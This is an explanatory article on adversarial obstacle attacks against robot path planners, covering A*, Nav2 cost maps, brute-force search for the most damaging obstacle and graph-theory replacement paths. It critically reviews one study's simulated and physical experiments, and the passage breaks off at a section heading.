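# Adversarial attacks on robot path planning: brute-force probing, the role of the environment, and what they show about robustness

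## How does a robot plan a path, and what can an attacker change?

Path planning means computing a collision-free route for a robot from a start position to a goal. Delivery robots, warehouse vehicles, drones, self-driving cars and factory arms all depend on it. An adversarial attack on a path planner is a deliberate change to the robot's surroundings, or to its record of them, that makes the planner return a longer route, a dangerous one or none at all. Researchers stage such attacks mainly to test robustness, since ordinary operation may never produce the worst case. The work is fairly recent. *Adversarial Planning* (Vie, Sheatsley and colleagues, 2022) observed that existing planning algorithms "assume non-adversarial settings", and *Occluding the Solution Space* (Tang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) still described attacks on the planners of robot arms as underexplored.

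### From sensor to motor

Suppose a small wheeled robot carries parcels from a loading bay to an office at the far end of a building. It runs Nav2, an open-source navigation system built on ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2), which the robot's programs use to exchange messages.

The robot first needs to know where it is. Wheel sensors measure how far it has rolled, which gives a smooth estimate of its motion, but small errors add up. To correct these errors, a laser scanner measures the distance to surrounding surfaces, and a localization program compares those distances with a stored floor plan. If no floor plan exists, the robot can build one as it drives.

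The next part is the cost map, which Nav2's *Navigation Concepts* describes as a regular grid whose cells are unknown, free, occupied or inflated. One of its layers holds the stored floor plan, another adds obstacles from current sensor data, and an inflation layer enlarges every obstacle to allow for the robot's size. In the example configuration in Nav2's *costmap 2d*, each cell is 5 centimetres across, the robot has a radius of 22 centimetres, and the map updates once a second.

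Without inflation, a planner that treated the robot as a point would send the robot's sides into door frames. Nav2 therefore gives an obstacle cell a "lethal" cost of 254 on the ROS scale, where free space is 0. Cells within the robot's inscribed radius (the radius of the largest circle that fits inside its outline) get 253, and the cost falls exponentially beyond that. According to Nav2's *Inflation Layer Parameters*, the inflated zone reaches 55 centimetres from the obstacle by default and the default decay factor is 10, so the cost shrinks to about 37 percent of its value with each further 10 centimetres.

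Inflation also enlarges any obstacle an attacker adds. If a single occupied cell 5 centimetres wide is added to the middle of a 90-centimetre doorway, 42.5 centimetres remain on either side. The robot in the example needs 44, so the planner will treat the doorway as blocked.

The global planner searches the cost map for a complete route from the loading bay to the office. The local planner, which Nav2 calls a controller, then steers along that route. It uses a smaller map of the immediate surroundings, typically projects the robot's motion a short way ahead, and repeatedly sends speed and turning commands to the motors. The local planner handles a person stepping into the corridor, but the global planner has to find another route if the whole corridor is blocked.

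Nav2 also has recovery behaviours for a robot that gets stuck, such as backing up, spinning in place or calling a human operator. Its documentation describes how a faulty perception system can fill the map with "fake obstacles", for which the remedy is to clear the cost map. But these behaviours respond to failures, and a single false obstacle that leaves a longer route open doesn't cause one, so the robot takes the longer route.

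### How A* finds a route

The standard global planner is A* (pronounced "A-star"), which Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, introduced for graphs: sets of points, or nodes, with a cost attached to each link between them. On a cost map the nodes are cells and the links are moves to neighbouring cells. For each cell n that it reaches, A* computes

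f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost of the cheapest path from the start to n found so far, and h(n) is an estimate of the cost still to come. On a floor plan the straight-line distance from n to the goal can serve as the estimate.

A* keeps a list of open cells, which it has reached but not yet examined. It takes the open cell with the smallest f, computes f for that cell's neighbours, adds them to the list, and repeats until the cell it takes is the goal. It stores each cell's predecessor so that it can trace the route back to the start. If A* later finds a path that gives an examined cell a smaller f, it puts that cell back on the list.

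Say the parcel robot stands at a junction. A cell in the left-hand corridor is 10 metres from the robot and 20 metres in a straight line from the office, so its f is 30. A cell in the right-hand corridor is 12 metres from the robot and 25 from the office, so its f is 37. A* explores the left-hand corridor first. If that corridor bends away from the office, f rises, and once it passes 37 the search switches to the right-hand corridor.

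Hart, Nilsson and Raphael proved that A* finds a lowest-cost route if h never exceeds the true remaining cost, a route exists, and every step costs at least some fixed positive amount. Straight-line distance meets the condition on h if cost means distance, since no route is shorter than a straight line. The proof uses the fact that, at any moment before the search ends, some open cell lies on a lowest-cost route. Because h does not overestimate, the f of that cell is no larger than the route's total cost. A goal reached by a higher-cost path has a larger f, so A* would examine the open cell first. Setting h to zero everywhere preserves the guarantee, though the search then generally examines more cells. An estimate that is too high can speed up the search, but the guarantee no longer holds.

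The guarantee applies to the lowest-cost route, which is also the shortest only if cost measures distance alone. With inflation switched on, a path down the middle of a corridor can have a lower cost than a shorter one along the wall. The route is also only the best that the grid permits, which may be slightly longer than the best a robot could physically drive.

### Other families of planners

A* and D* Lite are search-based planners. D* Lite repairs its route when the map changes and is a common choice for vehicles that discover obstacles as they move.

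A grid works for a robot on a floor but not for an arm with seven joints, because the arm's configuration space (the set of all positions it can take) has seven dimensions. At 100 steps per joint, a grid would need 100 trillion cells. Sampling-based planners instead draw random positions, discard those where the arm would collide with something, and connect the rest. RRT grows a branching tree outward from the start, while PRM* builds a network of sampled positions and looks for a route through it. Given enough time, these planners will almost certainly find a route if there is one, but they cannot prove that there is none, so in practice they are given a time limit. Tang and colleagues allowed five seconds per attempt. An attacker can therefore make an arm's planner fail without blocking every route, by making the remaining routes too hard to find in the time allowed.

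Optimization-based planners start from a rough trajectory and improve it step by step to minimize a cost function. Vemprala and Kapoor (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Optimization based Planners*, write this function as a weighted sum of two terms, one for qualities such as smoothness and one for avoiding collisions. The collision term depends on the positions of obstacles, so anyone who moves an obstacle changes the cost function and can make it harder to minimize.

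Learned planners replace some or all of the explicit search with a neural network trained on data. It is hard to inspect how such a network arrives at a route. Xiong and Jagannathan (2024) warn in *Manipulating Neural Path Planners via Slight Perturbations* that an attacker could hide behaviour in the network that, when triggered, sends a delivery robot to the wrong address, traps it in one area or makes it circle until it has wasted its energy. This attack alters the planner itself, whereas the attacks on conventional planners alter only the planner's inputs.

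### Where an attacker can act

An attacker can most directly change the physical scene. A box in the corridor is a real obstacle, and the sensors detect it correctly. Tang and colleagues study this case for a robot arm, with a limited number of boxes of fixed size. The obstacle can also move. In Vemprala and Kapoor's experiments, it is a second robot that keeps repositioning itself around its target. Physical attacks require no access to the robot's software, but someone has to place the object, and people nearby can see and remove it.

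An attacker can also corrupt the sensor readings without changing the scene. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on robots and other machines that act in the physical world, lists spoofing (feeding a sensor a false signal) and jamming (drowning out the true signal) among the attacks that can cause navigation failure. *White-box and black-box adversarial attacks to obstacle avoidance* (2023) concerns an attacker that is itself a robot and disturbs the readings of another robot on its way to a goal.

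Further along the chain, an attacker can change the stored map or the messages that carry it between programs. In *Exploring Adversarial Obstacle Attacks in Search-based Path Planning for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Szvoren, Liu and colleagues (2025) add a false obstacle to the cost map while the corridor stays empty. A bystander would see only a robot taking a longer route for no visible reason. Their attacker uses malicious software on the robot or intercepts its communications. The same access would allow other changes, such as shifting the robot's estimated position or delaying sensor messages until they are out of date.

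How a defender could detect an attack depends on which of the three places the attacker changes. A false obstacle in the map may contradict the laser scanner, and a false laser reading may contradict a camera, but a real box creates no contradiction because it is actually there.

Vie and colleagues model these attacks more abstractly, with an attacker who removes actions from the set available to the planner. On a map, this means deleting a possible move from one point to the next. The search that follows is the same whether a crate, a false sensor reading or an edited map deleted the move.

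### What the attacker wants and knows

The mildest aim is to delay the robot. Szvoren and colleagues chose it because a late robot is less likely to set off an alarm than one that has stopped. The obstacle in their attack must be large enough to force a detour but still leave a route open. They are mainly concerned with financial harm, but note that delaying a rescue robot could lead to deaths. With a small change, the same attack can divert the robot. The attacker chooses the obstacle that sends it past a particular point, where a thief might be waiting, instead of the one that delays it most.

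To make the planner fail, an attacker must leave it with no valid route, or none it can find in time. Vie and colleagues place delay and failure on a single scale, the cost of the plan, and assign an impossible plan infinite cost. The worst outcome they describe is a robot that will never arrive and does not detect this, so its planner keeps searching almost forever.

To cause a collision, an attacker needs the map to be missing an obstacle rather than to contain extra ones. Szvoren and colleagues cite work by Wu and colleagues on "blind-spot" attacks, in which an object sits where the robot's sensors cannot reach it. The planner then returns a route that is collision-free on the map but runs into the object in the room.

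Attacks differ widely in how much the attacker has to know. In Szvoren and colleagues' threat model, the attacker has the map, the robot's current position and its goal. They argue that this is reasonable because robots work in the same buildings day after day. The attack software also runs A*, so it can compute the robot's chosen route without observing it. Vie and colleagues distinguish five levels of knowledge. At the lowest level, the attacker knows only the start and the goal and has to act before planning begins. At the highest, the attacker intervenes while the robot is moving and knows both the planner's estimate h and the robot's next step.

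The term "black-box attack" covers attackers with quite different knowledge and abilities. Vemprala and Kapoor's attacker cannot see the cost function, but knows the whole map, tracks the target's position and learns from how the target swerves. Tang and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot query or simulate the planner, but knows the arm's shape and joints, sees the scene and knows the goal. Knowing one chosen route would be of limited use against a sampling-based planner anyway, because random sampling can produce a different route on the next attempt. Tang and colleagues instead place obstacles where a large share of the arm's possible positions overlap.

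### Why a correct planner can still be defeated

Hart, Nilsson and Raphael's theorem applies to the graph that A* searches. If an attacker closes the left-hand corridor on the parcel robot's map, A* returns the route through the right-hand corridor, which is the cheapest route on that map, so the theorem still holds. If the corridor is actually open, the robot drives past it and arrives late, even though the planner has fully met its specification. If the attacker instead blocks the corridor with a real crate, the map is accurate too.

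The guarantee also gives the attacker some help. Extra obstacles can never improve the best route, so a badly chosen one at worst does nothing for the attacker. And because the planner reliably returns the best route, anyone with the same map can work out beforehand how good that route would be for each possible obstacle. Brute-force search relies on this predictability.

A programmer can correct a planner that crashes or returns a worse route when its map contains a better one. An obstacle attack involves no such error in the planner. Szvoren and colleagues' attack does depend on a security breach elsewhere in the system, and closing the breach would stop it, but that would not prevent someone from physically placing an obstacle, such as a crate, in the robot's way.

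Errors in image recognition are also a separate problem. A network that misreads a stop sign misclassifies a genuine image, whereas a planner under an obstacle attack plans correctly for the map it is given. Recognition errors can still affect planning, since a false detection may become an obstacle in the planner's input. Sadeghi and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, searched for such errors in simulated driving. The distinction is less clear for learned planners, because they generally lack a guarantee like that of A*, and a bad route may result from the map, the network or both.

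A proof of correctness therefore cannot measure robustness. Researchers instead set an attack budget, which limits what the attacker may change, and measure how much worse the planner does. Without a limit, the attacker could wall the robot in and any planner would fail. Szvoren and colleagues allow one obstacle. Vie and colleagues remove at most ten actions, usually out of thousands. Tang and colleagues allow one, three or five cubes with 5-centimetre edges and keep them at least 10 centimetres from both the arm's starting position and its goal.

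## How does brute-force search find the obstacle that causes the longest detour?

Brute-force search tries the candidate obstacles one at a time and keeps the most damaging. Szvoren and colleagues call their version the brute-force obstacle attack. It is a short loop around the ordinary planner:

1. Run A* from start to goal on the unaltered map. Store this route as the longest found so far.
2. Place an obstacle at one step of the route and run A* again.
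3. If the new route is longer than the longest so far, store it together with the obstacle's position.
4. Take the obstacle away and repeat for the next step, until every step has had its turn.
5. Add the stored obstacle to the robot's map.

Vie and colleagues had described the same procedure three years earlier for planning problems in general, with an attacker who deletes one action of the plan at a time. A plan of p actions requires p + 1 planner calls. They considered this impractical because computing even one plan is slow in many planning problems. Finding a path through a floor plan is much easier, so an attacker can practically run A* several hundred times.

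### A worked example

In the grid below, S is the start, G is the goal and # is a wall. The robot moves in four directions, and (3,2) means column 3, row 2.

```
        0 1 2 3 4 5 6
row 0   . . . # . . .
row 1   . . . # . . .
row 2   S . . . . . G
row 3   . . . # . . .
row 4   . . . . . . .
```

The direct route along row 2 takes 6 steps and passes through five cells between start and goal. With an obstacle at (1,2), the robot steps into row 1 or row 3 to pass it and returns to row 2 before the wall, so the whole route takes 8 steps. An obstacle at (5,2) has the same effect on the other side of the wall.

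An obstacle at (3,2) fills the opening in the wall, so the robot has to use the one in row 4, and the route grows to 10 steps. A single obstacle at (2,2) or (4,2) also makes the route 10 steps, because the robot can enter the opening only from (2,2) and leave it only through (4,2).

The search calls the planner six times, once for the original route and once for each of the five obstacle placements. Three placements tie for the longest route, at 10. The pseudo-code replaces the stored obstacle only when a new route is strictly longer, so it keeps (2,2), which it tests first.

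### Why only cells on the route need testing

Apart from the start and the goal, the grid has 30 free cells, and the search tests five of them. The other 25 are off the original route, so an obstacle in one of them leaves the route open and cannot lengthen it. For example, an obstacle at (3,4) closes the opening in row 4, which the robot was not going to use. *Finding the Most Vital Node of a Shortest Path* (Nardelli, Proietti and Widmayer, 2001) starts from the same observation about communication networks.

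If several routes tie for shortest, an obstacle delays the robot only if it lies on all of them. Any harmful cell is therefore on both the robot's route and the attacker's, so the attacker doesn't need to know which route the robot will pick. In open space there may be no such cell. For example, the shortest route between opposite corners of an empty 3-by-3 block of cells takes 4 steps, and a single obstacle always leaves another 4-step route. The search then ends without storing an obstacle, and the pseudo-code doesn't handle this case.

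### Wide obstacles, inflation and imperfect planners

The proof assumes that an obstacle closes exactly one cell. A larger obstacle can block part of the route even when its centre is off the route, and such a position may cause the longest detour. Suppose the route runs along row 0, against the wall of a wide corridor, and the obstacle is a bar three cells long that points across the corridor. If the bar is centred on row 0, it closes rows 0 and 1, and its third cell falls inside the wall. The robot then passes in row 2 and takes 4 extra steps. If the bar is centred on row 1, it closes rows 0, 1 and 2, and the robot takes 6 extra steps. A search that only centres obstacles on route cells misses this position.

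Kostitsyna, Löffler and colleagues (2019), in *Most vital segment barriers*, solved a geometric version of the problem in which one thin, straight barrier is placed in a room with straight walls and no pillars. They prove that some best placement has an end of the barrier at a corner of the walls. If a best barrier touched no wall, the routes around its two ends would have to be equally long, because otherwise sliding it lengthwise would lengthen the shorter one. But a barrier in that position can always be pushed in some direction that lengthens both routes, so a best barrier must touch a wall. Similar arguments then bring one end to a corner. Their algorithm finds the best placement in time proportional to the number of corners, after a separate check for barriers that would block the room completely.

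Inflation also widens an obstacle. On the parcel robot's 5-centimetre grid, Nav2's default inflation reaches 11 cells in every direction. The proof still holds if the attacker tests every position from which the inflated zone touches the route. For a straight 30-metre route in open space, that raises the number of positions from about 600 to nearly 14,000.

The pseudo-code compares route lengths, whereas A* minimizes cost. According to the ROS Wiki, the global planner of the original ROS has a default neutral cost of 50 and multiplies cost-map values by 3, so a cell with a value of 50 has the same cost as four free cells. An extra obstacle cannot lower the cost of the best route, but it can make that route shorter. If the robot had been taking a wide loop to stay clear of some shelves, blocking that loop may send it down a shorter, tighter aisle. The pseudo-code discards such placements because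 the new route is shorter.

Finally, the first route has to be optimal, as Vie and colleagues point out for their version. If it is unnecessarily long, an obstacle elsewhere may lead the planner to an even longer one. Brute force then finds the worst obstacle among those it tests, but may miss a worse one off the route. Real planners can have this problem. The A* option of the same ROS planner calculates costs with moves in four directions but traces the route in eight, so the ROS Wiki warns that the result may not be fully optimal. Nav2's maintainers chose not to carry the package over to ROS 2, partly because it "introduces suboptimal behaviors", according to ROS Index.

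### What the pseudo-code leaves open

Szvoren and colleagues give no dimensions for their obstacle, although a small difference in size can determine whether a robot gets past. A box 1 metre wide in the middle of a 2-metre-wide corridor leaves 50 centimetres on either side, so the parcel robot, which needs 44, swerves around it. If the box is 1.2 metres wide, the gaps shrink to 40 centimetres and the robot can't get through.

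The pseudo-code also doesn't define the length of a route when A* finds none. If a missing route counts as infinitely long, the search will select obstacles that stop the robot altogether, although this attacker wants only a delay. If it counts as zero, the search will never select them. For the physical robot, Szvoren and colleagues made sure that the obstacle did not block every path. If (3,4) were also a wall in the example grid, an obstacle at (2,2), (3,2) or (4,2) would leave no route, and the attacker would have to settle for 8 steps. The loop must also skip the start and the goal, since an obstacle on either always makes planning fail.

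Path length only roughly approximates travel time. Robots slow down for turns and narrow gaps, so if two detours are the same length, the one with more corners will usually take longer. The local planner may also steer the robot along a slightly different path from the one A* found. If the grid allows diagonal moves, the number of steps doesn't measure length correctly, because a diagonal step is about 1.4 times as long as a straight one.

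### Why the search runs while the robot is moving

The search needs one run of A* for every cell on the route, and each run takes longer on a larger map. If a run takes 20 milliseconds, searching the 600-cell route takes about 12 seconds. If the attack held back the route until the search finished, the robot would stand still for those 12 seconds after receiving its goal.

Szvoren and colleagues avoid the pause by running two parts of the program, called threads, in parallel. The first computes the normal route and starts the robot. Once that route exists, the second tests an obstacle at each candidate position while the robot drives, then adds to the map the one that causes the longest detour.

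The robot may pass the chosen cell before the search finishes, which makes the obstacle too late. At one cell per second, the robot in the example reaches (2,2) after two seconds, so the five test runs have to finish before then. An obstacle at (4,2) would allow almost four seconds, but the pseudo-code breaks ties in favour of the earlier cell.

The lengths also become outdated once the robot is moving, because the search measures every detour from the starting point, and a robot under way may have to turn back. The table compares the total number of steps when the obstacle is on the map from the beginning with the total when it appears while the robot is one cell away.

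| Obstacle | In the map from the beginning | Appears one cell ahead |
|---|---|---|
| (1,2) | 8 | 8 |
| (2,2) | 10 | 10 |
| (3,2) | 10 | 10 |
| (4,2) | 10 | 12 |
| (5,2) | 8 | 8 |

With the obstacle at (4,2), the robot has taken three steps and is standing in the opening when it meets the obstacle. It has to back out and go through row 4, which adds 9 steps. So (4,2) is the worst placement for a moving robot, but the pseudo-code selects (2,2). Nardelli, Proietti and Widmayer (2001) study the corresponding problem for broken network links in *A faster computation of the most vital edge of a shortest path*. Their longest-detour problem is to find the link whose failure adds the most distance, measured from the point where a message meets it.

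### Replacement paths: the same problem in graph theory

The grid can be treated as a graph, with a node for each free cell and an edge, or link, for each possible move between neighbours. An obstacle removes one node and its edges, so the worst single obstacle is the one that removes what graph theorists call the most vital node of the route. Sha and Corley posed the problem of finding this node in *Most vital links and nodes in weighted networks* (1982), more than forty years before the attack on A*. The best route after a removal is called a replacement path, and the replacement-paths problem is to find the length of this path for the removal of each node or edge on the original route.

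The obvious method is to replan for each node on the route. For a graph with n nodes and m edges, one run of Dijkstra's algorithm, which works like A* with h set to zero, takes O(m + n log n) time, meaning that on large graphs the running time grows no faster than a fixed multiple of m + n log n. A route can contain up to n nodes, so replanning for all of them takes O(mn + n² log n). Nardelli and colleagues report that the original algorithm for the most vital node was no faster. Their own takes O(m + n log n), the same order as a single search. Malik, Mittal and Gupta had reached the same bound for the single most vital arc in *The k most vital arcs in the shortest path problem* (1989). *The Complexity of Finding Most Vital Arcs and Nodes*, by Bar-Noy, Khuller and Schieber, later corrected some errors in that work and proved that the problem becomes NP-hard for k arcs or nodes.

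The faster algorithms save time by reusing distances. For a removed edge, Nardelli and colleagues first compute the distance of every node from the start and from the goal. They then divide the nodes into a near side, which the stored shortest paths from the start reach without the removed edge, and a far side, which those paths reach only through it. A replacement path has to cross from near to far by some other edge, say from x to y. The removal has not changed the distance from the start to x, and they prove that it has not changed the distance from y to the goal either. The length of the replacement path is therefore

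min [ d(start, x) + w(x, y) + d(y, goal) ]

taken over all crossing edges, where d is the stored distance and w is the length of the edge. The program only has to look up the distances and add them.

In the example, with an obstacle at (3,2), the robot can cross from (3,4) to (4,4). The first cell is 5 steps from the start and the second is 4 steps from the goal, so the new route takes 5 + 1 + 4 = 10 steps, the same length A* found after a full replan.

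Removing a node is harder because it may also cut off side branches whose distances from the start have to be recomputed. Nardelli and colleagues show that the branches of different route nodes never overlap, so all the recomputations together take about as long as one search.

Nardelli and colleagues later reduced the time for edges further, to O(m·α(m,n)), where α grows so slowly that it stays below 5 on any realistic graph. *Replacement Paths via Row Minima of Concise Matrices* (Lee and Lu, 2013) solved both the edge and node versions in O(n) time on undirected planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing edges. A grid with moves in four directions is planar, so ranking every cell on the route takes time proportional to the size of the map. Diagonal moves cross each other, so a grid that allows them falls under Lee and Lu's bound for general undirected graphs, O(m + n log n).

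*A Simple Algorithm For Replacement Paths Problem* (2015) handles both edges and nodes in a single run. It takes O(m + l²) time in addition to computing shortest paths from one node, where m is the number of edges in the graph and l is the number on the route. For a 600-step route, l² is 360,000, which is less than the 400,000 cells in a map of a 50-by-20-metre building with 5-centimetre cells.

These methods suit some features of a robot's map better than others. Nardelli and colleagues note that theirs also works when nodes have costs, as the cells of a cost map do. One-way aisles are a problem because they make the graph directed. *Faster Replacement Paths* (2010) reports that no known algorithm for dense directed graphs was much faster than cubic time. For removed nodes, Lee and Lu still listed repeated runs of Dijkstra's algorithm as the best known method.

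An inflated obstacle also doesn't correspond to a single removed node, because it closes a patch of cells and raises the traversal cost of others nearby. The graph algorithms also compute the shortest routes, which a robot's planner may not return. Brute force needs hundreds of searches, but each one runs the planner on the altered map. If the attacker's copy of the planner and its settings match the robot's, the predicted detour includes the effects of inflation and any faults in the planner.

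## What happened when the attack was tried on simulated and physical robots?

Szvoren and colleagues ran their attack on a wheeled robot in a simulated warehouse and on a four-legged robot in three small physical test areas. In each case the attacker knew the map, the start and the goal, and added one false obstacle to the cost map. The attack made the simulated robot's trips 36 percent longer on average. The physical robot's trips took 32 percent longer on average, but the effect varied widely, from almost no delay on one map to nearly double the travel time on another.

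### The warehouse and the three physical maps

The simulation ran in Gazebo, a program that models a robot, its sensors and its surroundings. The robot was a TurtleBot 3 Waffle, a small wheeled machine with a 360-degree laser scanner. Szvoren and colleagues took the warehouse and the planning software from an existing project and used A* as the global planner. The local planner was a PID controller, which corrects the steering based on how far the robot has strayed from its route, how long the error has lasted and how fast it is changing.

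The attack ran as an extra ROS program on the simulated robot. The experiment assumed that the attacker had already broken in, so it did not test how hard it would be to get such a program onto a working robot. The team limited the attacker to one obstacle to make detection less likely, but they did not run any attack-detection software or measure whether the attack would escape detection.

Every simulated trip began in the centre of the warehouse and ended at one of 23 goals. For each goal, the robot made three normal trips and three under attack. The team recorded how long each trip took and, for the attacked trips, where the obstacle was, how long it took to appear, and whether it appeared before the robot got there. Most of the damaging obstacle positions were in narrow passages and at corners.

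The physical robot was a four-legged Unitree Go1. It crossed three small maps called "tunnel", "turn" and "t-wall", again with three normal and three attacked trips on each. Here the attack ran inside the global planner. The local planner used the Timed-Elastic-Band method, which treats the next stretch of the route as a flexible band and adjusts its shape and timing to keep the robot clear of obstacles.

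A motion-capture system measured the Go1's position 960 times a second. This removed most of the localization error, which made the planner's effect easier to see, but a delivery robot in an office building has to rely on its own sensors. The obstacle was also false, so the tests don't show how the robot would respond to a real box on the floor.

### The measured delays

| Setting | Map | Mean delay | Mean percentage delay | Success rate |
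|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | warehouse | 17.78 s | 36.01% | 91.3% |
| Physical | tunnel | 10.07 s | 86.08% | 100% |
| Physical | turn | 0.23 s | 1.75% | 100% |
| Physical | t-wall | 1.57 s | 9.65% | 100% |
| Physical | all three maps | 3.95 s | 32.49% | 100% |

A normal trip took the physical robot about 11.7 seconds in the tunnel, 13.1 on the turn and 16.3 at the t-wall, calculated by dividing each delay by its percentage. With the false obstacle in its map, the Go1 needed almost 22 seconds for the tunnel trip, because the obstacle blocked the direct route and the robot took a different one. On the turn map, the attacked trip took 13.4 seconds.

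At the t-wall, the robot had no other route, so the obstacle had to leave it room to pass. The obstacle still delayed the Go1 by a second and a half.

The last row of the table is the plain average of the three maps, and the tunnel accounts for about 85 percent of the delay in seconds. Without the tunnel, the average falls to 0.9 seconds, or 5.7 percent. A fourth map could have raised or lowered the overall figure substantially, so 32 percent is not a useful estimate of how much the attack would delay a Go1 elsewhere.

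### What counted as a success

The attack had a 100 percent success rate on one map, even though the robot lost only a quarter of a second there. Szvoren and colleagues do not define success formally, but they recorded whether each obstacle appeared before the robot reached its position, and they attribute the failures to obstacles that appeared too late or in poor places. Success therefore seems to mean that the obstacle was in the map in time to affect the route, with no minimum delay required. They call the size of the delay the more meaningful measure.

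The simulated rate of 91.3 percent corresponds to 63 of 69 attacked trips, or 21 of 23 goals. In the remaining cases, the robot got past with little disruption.

Obstacles came late because the robot was already driving while the search ran. Testing all N cells of a route at t seconds each takes N × t seconds. If the robot crosses a cell in s seconds, it has by then crossed N × t / s cells, which is a fraction t / s of the route. For example, if a test takes 20 milliseconds and the robot crosses a 5-centimetre cell in 0.2 seconds, the robot will have driven the first tenth of the route, whatever its length, before the obstacle appears. An obstacle placed in that tenth comes too late.

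The 91.3 percent success rate mostly reflects how fast the computer was compared with the robot, because the pseudo-code inserts the obstacle as soon as the search ends. Szvoren and colleagues interpret the rate as a sign that the algorithm is good at identifying the best time to insert the obstacle, but the pseudo-code has no step for choosing a time. They also observe that obstacles inserted early tend to cause smaller delays, because the robot has little ground to retrace. The attack doesn't account for this, since it measures every detour from the starting point.

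The average delay of 17.78 seconds appears to include the failed attempts. If those caused no delay, the successful ones averaged about 19.5 seconds.

### Were the delays worse on the physical robot?

Szvoren and colleagues describe the physical delays in their abstract as "even more pronounced" than the simulated ones, but their results table doesn't support this. The average physical delay was lower both in seconds (3.95 against 17.78) and as a percentage (32.49 against 36.01). The tunnel was the only physical map with a higher percentage than the simulated average, and even there the robot lost fewer seconds. The comparison in seconds is somewhat unfair because the simulated trips were much longer, but the percentages account for trip length.

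The abstract also describes all the physical attacks as "successfully rerouting the robot". But according to the results section, the robot at the t-wall was not fully redirected. On the turn map, the robot arrived 0.23 seconds late, so it is unlikely to have taken a long detour.

The number of trips has a smaller discrepancy. Twenty-three goals and three physical maps make 26 tasks, which at six trips each comes to 156, but the paper gives 157. Szvoren and colleagues gave the same count in April 2025 and kept it, along with the claim about physical delays, in their December 2025 revision. The extra trip was probably not an attacked one in the simulation, at least if the success rate is a share of trips, because no whole number out of 70 comes to 91.3 percent. Either the stated design or the count is slightly wrong, though one trip more or less would barely change the averages.

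Even if the physical delays had been larger, it would be hard to say why, because the Go1 differed from the TurtleBot in its body, local planner, localization and the size of its surroundings. A proper test of transfer would use the same layout and task in simulation and in the physical trials.

### How much can three trips show?

A robot's travel time varies from trip to trip, even on the same route. The robot may start turning a moment later or slow down a little more beside a wall, and a legged robot can also lose time on an uneven step. A small difference between two averages of three trips may come from this variation alone. The results table gives no standard deviations, which would show how much the times varied, but one can calculate how consistent the times would have to be for each delay to be distinguishable from normal variation.

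With three normal and three attacked trips, a t-test at the 5 percent level detects a difference only if it is at least about 2.3 times the standard deviation of individual trip times. The tunnel delay of 10.07 seconds is significant if that standard deviation is below 4.4 seconds, a very generous allowance for a 12-second trip. The t-wall delay is significant only if the standard deviation is below 0.7 seconds, so it is plausible but less certain. The turn delay requires a standard deviation below 0.1 seconds. A walking robot is unlikely to repeat a 13-second trip that precisely, so the true delay on the turn map may well be zero.

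The perfect success rate on the physical robot is based on only nine trips. If each attack had the same 8.7 percent chance of failure as in the simulation, all nine would still succeed about 44 percent of the time. Short routes may also have helped, since they give the search fewer positions to test.

More careful experiments do not take much more work. *Natural-Language to Nav2* (2026) compared two ways of adding a no-go zone to a cost map, a legitimate use of the mechanism that the attack exploits. The experimenters ran each condition five times in Gazebo, alternated between conditions, restarted the simulator, the robot and the navigation software before every run, and reported standard deviations. Alternating is especially important on a physical robot, because a battery that runs down during the day could otherwise make whichever condition is tested second look slower.

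The simulated average is more reliable than the physical one because it covers 23 goals. But all 23 are in one warehouse and all the trips start from the same point, so repeating the trips would make the average more precise without making it more representative of other buildings.

### The missing comparison with a random obstacle

Szvoren and colleagues compare the chosen obstacle with no obstacle, and do not test one placed at random. Their results therefore show that the false obstacle delays the robot, but not how much of the delay comes from using brute-force search to place it.

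In the seven-by-five example grid from the previous section, the worst obstacle adds 4 steps to the route. An obstacle placed at random on one of the five cells between start and goal adds 3.2 steps on average, so an attacker who picks a cell on the route without searching gets 80 percent of the effect. An obstacle placed at random anywhere on the grid adds only about half a step on average, because most cells are off the route. In this small example, most of the attacker's advantage over random placement comes from knowing the route.

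It is unknown whether the same is true of the warehouse. The search may have contributed very little in the tunnel, since any obstacle that closed the tunnel would have forced the robot onto the other route. It could contribute a great deal in a large room with a single narrow door. Testing both kinds of random obstacle would show how much of the attack's effect comes from the search and how much from knowing the route, and in simulation the extra trips would have taken only computing time.

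Other researchers have used random placement as a control, including Tang and colleagues in their tests on robot arms. *Adversarial Obstacle Placement with Spatial Point Processes for Optimal Path Disruption* (Zhou, Ceyhan and Charyyev, 2025) simulates a traveller crossing a field of disks, some real obstacles and some harmless, who can find out which is which only at a cost. Compared with uniformly random layouts, evenly spaced disks raised the cost of crossing by up to 40 percent. Clustered disks lowered it by as much as 25 percent, because they left open corridors between the clusters. The attacker in this study has many obstacles and the traveller has imperfect information, so these percentages don't apply to a single false obstacle. But the results show that a layout can be worse for the attacker than random placement, which researchers can detect only if they test random placement too.

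### Does the flatter trend line show a threshold?

Szvoren and colleagues plotted how long each simulated trip took against the straight-line distance to its goal, with separate trend lines for normal and attacked trips. Both lines rise, but the line for attacked trips is less steep. They infer that obstacles have a fairly uniform impact at all distances, and they speculate about a "threshold effect" in which, once a task is difficult enough, extra distance no longer makes it disproportionately harder.

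A uniform delay would give two parallel lines, though. If the line for attacked trips is flatter, the gap between the lines shrinks with distance, so the robot lost less time on the way to distant goals. As an invented example, suppose a normal trip to a goal d metres away takes 10 + 2d seconds and an attacked trip takes 30 + 1.5d. The delay is then 15 seconds at 10 metres and 10 seconds at 20 metres. The lines cross at 40 metres, and beyond that the obstacle would seem to speed the robot up, so lines like these can describe only a limited range of distances.

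Nearby goals might also suffer longer delays for more ordinary reasons. The robot may have to drive much farther than the straight-line distance. A goal on the far side of a long shelf may be 3 metres away in a straight line, but if the false obstacle closes the nearest gap in the shelves, the robot may have to drive 15 metres to reach it. Goals like this raise the left-hand end of the trend line for attacked trips. Szvoren and colleagues also report large delays in the cramped left part of the warehouse. If many of the goals there happened to be close to the starting point, the cramped space, rather than distance, would make the trend line flatter.

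Obstacles that appear late could lower the trend line for longer routes. The search takes longer on these routes, so attacks may fail more often, and each failed attack adds a trip with hardly any delay. The team plotted success against distance, so they could have checked this by refitting the trend without the failed attacks.

The straight trend line is an interesting observation about this warehouse, but it also can't show a threshold, which would appear as a bend where the delay stops rising with distance and levels off. The threshold remains a guess. To test for it, the team would have to plot the delay itself against the length of the original route and check whether a bent line fits better than a straight one. Even then, 23 goals in a single building would be a small sample.

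### What the three maps do show

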